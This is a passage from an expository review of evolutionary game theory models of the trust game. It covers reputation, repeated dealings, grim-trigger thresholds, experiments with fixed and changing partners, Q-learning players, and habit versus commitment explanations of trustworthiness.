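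McNamara and colleagues' model similarly suggests that a small cost of checking does not destroy trust but does prevent complete honesty, because checking is worthwhile only if some trustees cheat. With the payoffs of 0.56 and 0.77 used above, checking is never worthwhile if it costs more than about 0.15, whatever the mixture of honest trustees and cheats. Trustors in the model can also see past decisions however rarely anyone trusts, but in a real population with little trust, there would be few decisions to see.

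A harder problem is that producing records takes effort. Masuda and Nakamura fix the share of buyers who rate sellers and assume that rating is effortless. They acknowledge that a real rater has to find out what happened and report it, while everyone benefits from the result. Buyers would then be tempted to leave the work to others, and trade would collapse if too many did. Masuda and Nakamura suggest rewarding raters or denying non-raters access to the labels, but they don't model either remedy.

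Wang and colleagues cite a related 2022 network study, *Costly reputation building still promotes the collective trust within the networked population*, which has a more optimistic conclusion, according to its title. More recent work combines reputation with trial-and-error learning. One example is *Q-learning update with second-order reputation …* (2025), listed in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026). According to its full title, this combination helps trust evolve on networks. In Q-learning, an individual keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff instead of copying a successful neighbour. Second-order reputation depends on both the action and whom it affected.

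Honest mistakes are also easier to deal with than deliberate deception. In most of these models, a trustee's return fraction or probability of cooperating is a fixed trait, so its past reliably predicts how it will treat the next trustor. But a person can build up a good record and then exploit it, or behave well only when somebody is watching. Masuda and Nakamura mention a similar case, a model in which cleaner fish, which eat parasites off other fish, treat some clients well to attract others and then exploit those they have attracted.

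The same assumption matters for explaining behaviour in anonymous experiments. The ProSocial World summary argues that people evolved where they had information about others, and therefore remain trusting and trustworthy even without it. In the model, trustees return money to uninformed trustors because each trustee has only one return fraction for everybody. If trustees could tell when nobody would find out, those who returned money only when others might learn of it would earn more, and there would again be nothing to sustain blind trust.

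## Repeated dealings and the limits of a one-shot game

A trustor who deals with the same trustee again needs no public record, because it remembers what happened last time. The models so far leave out repeated dealings, but many human dealings are with the same person repeatedly. The prospect of another round can give the trustee a reason to be honest even if nobody else hears about it.

### Three meanings of "repeated"

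The 10,000 rounds in Kumar and colleagues' simulations are successive generations of one-shot play. They give selection time to work, but a trustor who loses its stake has no way to hold that against the trustee who took it.

People can also play many one-shot games with changing partners, as tourists do with restaurants. A disappointed tourist may become more careful, but that mostly hurts the next restaurant. Unless other customers hear about it, the restaurant that served the bad meal loses almost nothing.

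Finally, the same two players can play many rounds together, so the trustor can respond to a betrayal by withholding the next investment. Evolutionary theorists call this direct reciprocity.

Keeping pairs together matters only if strategies can depend on what the partner did before, which strategies with a fixed x and r cannot do. In *Trust Among Strangers*, Bicchieri, Duffy and Tolle simulated the binary game with a tripled stake and a return of one half, using the four combined strategies described earlier. Investment died out, as it does in the replicator equations. More rounds per pair would not have changed this, because every fixed strategy earns 30 times as much in 30 rounds as in one, so the ratios between payoffs, on which their model depends, stay the same.

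### When the next round makes honesty pay

Suppose that after each round the pair plays another with probability δ, so that a relationship lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. The trustor invests x until the trustee cheats, and then never invests again. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. An honest trustee earns b(1 − r)x in every round, or b(1 − r)x/(1 − δ) in total, while a cheat takes bx once and gets nothing afterwards. Honesty pays at least as well if

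(1 − r)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ r

Waiting to cheat later doesn't help, because the expected future looks the same from every round. Both the multiplier and the size of the investment drop out. A trustee who has to return half the money needs at least an even chance of another round, and one who has to return 80% needs an 80% chance. (Bicchieri and colleagues give the condition for a return of one half. They use δ for the probability that the game ends, so in their paper it must be at most one half.)

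The trustor still profits only if the return fraction is above 1/b, so the threat of ending the relationship can support any fraction between 1/b and δ. With b = 3 and δ = 0.8, the fraction can be anywhere from just over 33% to 80%, so the threat alone does not determine how the pair divides its gains.

Here are the average total payoffs for b = 3, x = 1, r = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, which means a relationship lasts five rounds on average. The trustor's payoff comes first. These figures and the thresholds that follow from them are independent calculations from the rules of the game, not published results.

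| Trustor | Honest trustee | Trustee who always cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Invests until the first betrayal | 7.5, 7.5 | 4, 3 |
| Always invests | 7.5, 7.5 | 0, 15 |
| Never invests | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |

Against a trustor who stops after a betrayal, an honest trustee earns 7.5 and a cheat only 3. The trustor also runs a smaller risk than in a one-shot game. A cheat costs it one stake, whereas an honest trustee brings a profit of 0.5 in each of five rounds. If a share g of trustees are honest, conditional investing earns more than never investing when 7.5g + 4(1 − g) > 5, or g > 0.29. In the one-shot game, g had to exceed 0.67. The general condition is

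g > (1 − δ)/(br − δ)

which becomes the familiar 1/(br) when δ is zero.

A trustor can reduce the risk further by starting small, which a fixed x also rules out. Suppose it sends 0.2 in the first round and 1 in each later round, as long as the trustee returns half. It loses only 0.2 to a trustee who cheats at once and gains 2.1 on average from an honest one, so the required share of honest trustees falls to about 9%. Starting small doesn't protect the trustor from a trustee who returns half in the first round and keeps everything in the second, although in this example that trustee would earn more by staying honest.

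### How conditional trust wears away

Conditional investing is vulnerable when nearly all trustees are honest. Trustors who always invest then earn 7.5, the same as those who would stop after a betrayal, because there are no betrayals to respond to. Selection favors neither, so unconditional investors can become common by drift.

Unconditional investors can make cheating profitable again. If u is their share among investors, a trustee who always cheats earns 15u + 3(1 − u) on average, compared with 7.5 for an honest one, so cheating is more profitable once u exceeds 0.375. In general, the limit is (δ − r)/δ. When δ barely satisfies δ ≥ r, even a very small share of unconditional investors is enough to make cheating more profitable.

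Passing this limit doesn't necessarily destroy trust, since the cheats soon hurt the investors who let them in. If no trustor refuses to invest at the start, the replicator dynamics for the two roles are

du/dt = −4u(1 − u)(1 − g)

dg/dt = g(1 − g)(4.5 − 12u)

If unconditional investors have drifted to 60% when the first few cheats appear, the share of honest trustees falls to about 73%, but conditional investors spread because they lose less to cheats. Honesty then recovers, and only about 18% of investors remain unconditional. If unconditional investors have instead reached 90%, honesty falls to about 9% before it can recover. Even conditional investing then earns less than keeping the stake, so trustors who never invest can spread if a few are present. How well trust survives therefore depends on how many investors still respond to betrayal after a period in which they had no need to.

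A similar cycle occurs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) studied populations of 100 players who could respond to their partner's last move. Tit-for-tat, which copies that move, can replace constant defection. Unconditional cooperation then replaces tit-for-tat, and defectors replace the cooperators. In the trust game only the trustee can exploit the partner, so the cycle needs trustors to become careless and trustees to take advantage of it.

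Mistakes speed up the first of these changes. Suppose honest trustees accidentally fail to pay in 5% of rounds. A trustor who never forgives loses good partners and earns about 6.8 on average, while an unconditional investor earns about 7.1, so selection now favours leniency. A sensible compromise would be to withhold investment for a while and then try again. In the example, two rounds of punishment are enough to deter cheating, but one is not. Cheating once gains the trustee 1.5, while losing the next round's investment reduces its payoff by only 1.2 on average, because the relationship may end first. Losing two rounds reduces it by 2.16.

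Bicchieri and colleagues tested several such responses by giving players four strategies in each role. Trustors could always invest, never invest, follow the grim trigger, or be "hopeful", which meant withholding for one round after a betrayal, investing once more, and giving up if the trustee cheated again. Trustees could always return half, never return anything, return half until a trustor refused to invest, or be "selfish", which meant cheating until the trustor withheld an investment and returning money from then on. All 16 combinations began with equal shares.

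Trustors who never invest took over when relationships lasted one or two rounds, and grim triggers took over when they lasted three. This fits the δ condition, since a return of one half requires relationships of at least two rounds on average. In longer relationships, about 60% of the population ended up hopeful, 30% grim and 10% unconditionally trusting, and all of them met honest trustees. Because everyone trusted and returned money, an observer could easily have missed that most people's trust was conditional.

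The outcome depended on the starting mixture, however. When 85% of individuals began as unconditional investors who also returned money, about 60% of the final population combined hopeful investing with selfish behaviour as trustees. Selfish trustees exploit unconditional investors for as long as the relationship lasts. Against hopeful investors, they take 3 in the first round, get 0 in the second and earn 1.5 in each later round, which equals an honest trustee's total. When most individuals started out neither trusting nor trustworthy, relationships had to last ten rounds for trust to take over.

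These results look more secure than they are because the simulations gave each relationship a fixed length but included no trustee who could recognise the last round and cheat in it. In a three-round game against a grim trigger, such a trustee would earn 6, compared with 4.5 for an honest one. Trustors could then gain by withdrawing trust one round earlier, trustees by cheating earlier still, and trust could unravel from the end. Leaving out such trustees is reasonable for relationships with an uncertain end, but less so for a contract with an expiry date.

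### What people do with fixed and changing partners

Engle-Warnick and Slonim (2006), in *Inferring repeated-game strategies from actions*, tried to identify the strategies people use in repeated trust games. The trustor and the trustee started each round with 40 cents each. The trustor could send all 40, which became 80, and the trustee could keep everything or return 60. Returning 60 out of 80 is a return fraction of 0.75, so by the δ condition honesty should need a continuation probability at least that high. The experimenters reached the same figure and chose a slightly higher probability, 0.8, so that trust would be possible but not easy.

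The 56 participants kept the same role throughout. They played 20 relationships of uncertain length, averaging about five rounds, and then 20 that lasted exactly five rounds. In each relationship, they played with a randomly assigned, anonymous partner.

In relationships of uncertain length, an earlier betrayal by the same trustee reduced the odds that the trustor would invest by a factor of about 44. Engle-Warnick and Slonim also searched for simple rules that reproduced people's decisions exactly. For trustors in these relationships, one rule, investing until the first betrayal and never again, reproduced every decision in about 70% of cases. That figure overstates how many people followed the rule, because someone who always invests makes the same choices when no betrayal occurs. For the same reason, selection favors neither strategy unless a betrayal occurs.

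When trustees knew that a relationship would last exactly five rounds, the odds that they would return money were about 78 times lower in the last round than in the second. When the length was uncertain, the odds were only about five times lower in the fifth round. Even that smaller decline is puzzling, because the chance of another round was always 80%. Trustees may have felt that a long relationship was due to end, or they may have cared less about losing a partner who had already served them well.

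Other experiments with fixed partners found similar results. Brooks King-Casas and colleagues reported in 2005 that when the same two people played repeatedly, one player's reciprocity strongly predicted how much trust the other showed next. *The Trust-Building Game* (Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman, 2025) summarises an experiment by François Cochard and colleagues in which investments and returns both rose over the rounds, but trust often dropped suddenly near the end.

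The same incentive is much weaker if partners change. Suppose the trustee in the worked example cheats one of m trustors, and that trustor stops investing with anybody. The trustee gains 1.5 immediately and loses 1.5 each time the two are randomly paired again, which happens in one round out of m. With an average of four further rounds, the expected loss is 6/m. Cheating therefore pays if there are more than four trustors, unless the distrust spreads to other trustors.

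The economist Michihiro Kandori showed that in the prisoner's dilemma a single defection can spread through a group, as each victim stops cooperating with everyone, and that fear of this contagion can keep strangers cooperating. Huan Xie and Yong-Ju Lee extended the argument to the trust game. Duffy, Xie and Lee (2011) then tested it in *Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers*, with anonymous players who changed partners at random every period. They chose payoffs and group sizes for which the threat of contagion could, in theory, have sustained full trust.

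It didn't. Trust and returns both averaged around a third, and were about as common when the number of periods was known in advance, even though the threat then has no force in theory. With fixed partners, by contrast, a known end sharply reduced returns. The two experiments differ in other ways, but together they suggest that people respond much more to the prospect of meeting the same person again than to the future of their group.

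Duffy and colleagues found higher trust when investors could see a trustee's past choices in full. Trust also rose when investors could buy the record for a small fee, even though only about a quarter did. Trustees did not know who had looked, so the possibility of an informed investor may have been enough to restrain them.

### Conditional investment in groups

Withholding investment punishes cheats less precisely in a group, because it also hurts honest trustees. Liu and Chen (2022) studied this problem in *Conditional investment strategy in evolutionary trust games with repeated group interactions*, using the three-role game of Abbass and colleagues. Each individual is a conditional investor, a trustworthy trustee or an untrustworthy one. The investor pays a small cost to observe the group. It always invests in the first round, and afterwards only if the group contains at least M trustworthy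 trustees.

Their main example has 100 individuals who play in groups of four, with a continuation probability of 0.8. For each unit a trustee receives, it keeps 6 if it is trustworthy and 8 if it isn't. Suppose a group contains two investors, one trustworthy trustee and a fourth member who is also a trustee, and that M is 2. If the fourth member is trustworthy, the investors continue, and it earns 6 in each of five rounds, or 30 in all. If it is untrustworthy, they stop, and it earns 8 once. (Liu and Chen print the average number of rounds as one divided by the continuation probability, which would be 1.25. A trustworthy trustee would then earn only 7.5 and do worse than the cheat, so five is presumably what they meant.)

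Liu and Chen found that conditional investors and trustworthy trustees could together drive out untrustworthy trustees across a wide range of settings. Choosing M involves a tradeoff, though. An untrustworthy trustee can join a group of one investor and two trustworthy trustees without stopping the investment. Over five rounds it earns about 13.3, while a trustworthy trustee in its place would earn 10. A higher M makes it harder for untrustworthy trustees to hide among trustworthy ones, but it also makes investors abandon more groups that would have been profitable.

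These investors also respond to the composition of their group, which they observe at a cost, rather than to a betrayal they have suffered. The model therefore lies between direct reciprocity and models in which trustors buy information. It shows that conditional investment can sustain trust in groups, but not that people could sustain it from memory alone.

### Learning from one's own rounds

In all these evolutionary models, strategies spread when individuals copy others who earn more. But people often know what others do without knowing what they earn, and they also learn from their own successes and failures. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* cites an experiment in which imitation could account for only about 62% of changes in strategy.

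In Q-learning, introduced earlier, an individual has a separate estimate of each action's value for every situation it can recognise. After each round it revises the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + γ × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor γ sets how much weight future payoffs get. It is unrelated to the γ in the earlier chessboard model, which was the cost of a reward. The individual usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but occasionally tries one at random.

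One study in the review had two such learners play the binary trust game, taking turns as trustor and trustee. They learned to trust and to return money when α was low and γ was high, so that their estimates drew on many past rounds and gave weight to future rewards. When α is high, one bad round can overturn a learner's estimates, and a low γ leaves little weight on anything beyond the immediate gain from cheating.

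The review's conclusion that learning alone can explain trust, without reputation, networks or institutions, needs qualifying because the two learners never changed partners. Each could therefore learn that cheating today led to fewer investments tomorrow. A high γ has much the same effect on them as a high δ has in the grim-trigger calculation. Their learning explains how players who understand nothing about the game can discover direct reciprocity. This is a real advance on assuming a grim trigger from the start, but it doesn't explain trust between strangers who meet once.

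Results are less encouraging when partners change. In *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated 240 investors and 120 trustees who kept their roles and met at random in each round. Investors kept track of how each trustee had treated them, and trustees cared somewhat about their reputation. An investor who put in one unit got back m/2 from a trustworthy trustee and nothing from an untrustworthy one, with m between 2 and 6.

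Even at the most favourable settings, investors invested with a trustworthy trustee in at most about 21% of encounters. For m between 3.8 and 5.6, this share peaked at 9–19% and then fell to 4–13% by round 12,000. In longer runs, it kept falling at two of three settings and recovered late at the third.

Trustees are the main reason for the low ceiling. When m was 3, they returned money to about half of those who invested. At that rate, an investor who weighs gains and losses equally should invest only when m exceeds 4. A third of the investors gave losses twice the weight of gains, which raises their threshold to 6, and they hardly ever invested. Another third gave losses half the weight of gains, which lowers the threshold to 3, and they made most of the investments.

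The risk-seeking investors started trusting at a higher m than this calculation predicts. The midpoint of their rise in successful trust came at m = 4.24 when they ignored the future and at 3.61 when they valued it. It's not obvious why valuing the future helped this much, since an investor with 120 trustees could do little to keep any one of them honest.

The contrast between these two learning models resembles the one between Engle-Warnick and Slonim's fixed pairs and Duffy and colleagues' changing pairs. The resemblance is only suggestive, because the models also differ in payoffs, roles and what the learners can observe. The review notes that models of limited rationality other than Q-learning might fit the same behaviour, and that experimenters have done little to test the principles of reinforcement learning directly on people making these decisions.

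### Habit or commitment?

Many trustees in one-shot experiments return money even though there is no later round in which they could benefit from doing so. One explanation is that they carry over a habit from ordinary life, where most dealings are repeated. Baek and colleagues mention this idea, and Akdeniz and van Veelen attribute to Andrew Delton and colleagues a version in which, if true one-shot encounters are rare, it may not be worth telling them apart from repeated ones.

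In the worked example, suppose a trustee can't tell a single encounter from the start of a lasting relationship, and trustors invest until the first betrayal. A trustee who always returns half earns 1.5 from a single encounter and 7.5 from a relationship, while one who always cheats earns 3 from either. Returning money is the better habit if more than a quarter of first meetings lead to a relationship. That threshold is low enough to make the habit account at least plausible for trustees who can't tell the difference.

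One of Akdeniz and van Veelen's objections is that an individual could defect in the first round and start cooperating only if the game turned out to be repeated. This objection is weaker in the trust game than in the prisoner's dilemma, because a grim trigger trustor who is cheated in the first round never trusts that trustee again. Defecting first does work against forgiving trustors, such as the hopeful trustors of Bicchieri and colleagues. In the worked example, a trustee who cheats them once and is then honest earns 7.8 on average, slightly more than the 7.5 from being honest throughout.

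Another objection is that people do distinguish between situations. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperate more when another round is more likely. Engle-Warnick and Slonim's trustees also returned far less in a round they knew was the last. If people can recognise the last round of a relationship, it is hard to see why they would fail to recognise a game with only one round. Akdeniz and van Veelen also point out that nobody has established how rare one-shot encounters were in the distant past. Even between people who met every day, high-stakes opportunities may have been too rare for reciprocity to evolve in such cases.

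They prefer the commitment explanation described earlier, in which trustors invest because they can sense that a trustee would feel bad about keeping the money. The feeling has to be real to be convincing, so it doesn't disappear when the game is anonymous. On this view, trustees return money to strangers because they prefer to, not because they misjudge how long the relationship will last.

But an individual who could fake the signs of commitment would do better still. Akdeniz and van Veelen acknowledge this and expect a permanent contest between the committed, the pretenders and those who try to tell them apart. Their evidence that people can detect commitment comes mainly from the ultimatum game. In one experiment, people who saw only photographs did better than chance at guessing who had rejected an unfair offer. A comparable test for the trust game would be to see whether trustors can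 pick out the trustees who return money when nobody is watching.

Promises may provide another signal. In an experiment by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson, one player could invest 60 kronor, which became 100, and the other then proposed how to divide the money. When the second player could make a promise beforehand, more people invested, and the promises were mostly honest. But Eshaghi Gordji and Berahman cite a study in which promises made at players' request had no significant effect on trust, and about 41% of participants broke theirs.

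Akdeniz and van Veelen also cite Cox's evidence of reciprocity to argue against a general altruism carried over from other games, but the later failures to replicate that evidence weaken this part of their case.

Trustees return less in rounds they know are the last, which is a problem for both accounts. This is evidence against a rigid habit, but it also suggests that many trustees who return money earlier in a relationship are not committed to doing so. A mixture seems most likely, with most people returning money while it is profitable and a minority returning it regardless. Neither account predicts how much that minority should return, so we can't use an average return near one third in a one-shot experiment to choose between them.

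### Where a one-shot model is enough

The δ condition gives a rough test of when a modeller can ignore repetition. If the chance of another round is smaller than the share the trustee has to return, even the threat of ending the relationship for good cannot make honesty more profitable for the trustee. A one-shot model then gives the right incentives even though some pairs meet again. This applies to a buyer who expects the seller to pass on half the gains and has a 10% chance of returning to the same seller, and to many of the anonymous exchanges for which theorists have used the one-shot game.

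For such exchanges, a model with fixed x and r is enough to study how networks, fines or separate roles affect the spread of trust, and what happens to trustworthiness once nobody invests. It is also a useful baseline for longer relationships, because it shows what happens if trustors ignore betrayal.

Other questions need strategies that depend on history. These include how large a first investment should be and how quickly it should grow, how many mistakes a trustor should forgive, what happens as a known end approaches, and which return between 1/b and δ a pair settles on. In a one-shot model, a return of 40% is a trait of the trustee, but in a relationship the same trustee may return 40% to a trustor who would leave if it returned less, and nothing to one who would stay.

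A modeller who allows for history must also decide how much players remember and which responses are possible. Bicchieri and colleagues stress that their results hold only for the strategies they included. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) notes that most work on direct reciprocity lets players remember only the previous round. In one family of games it studied, populations with that much memory got stuck in a poor outcome, but they escaped when players could remember two rounds. The models described here leave open whether a longer memory would make a similar difference in the trust game.
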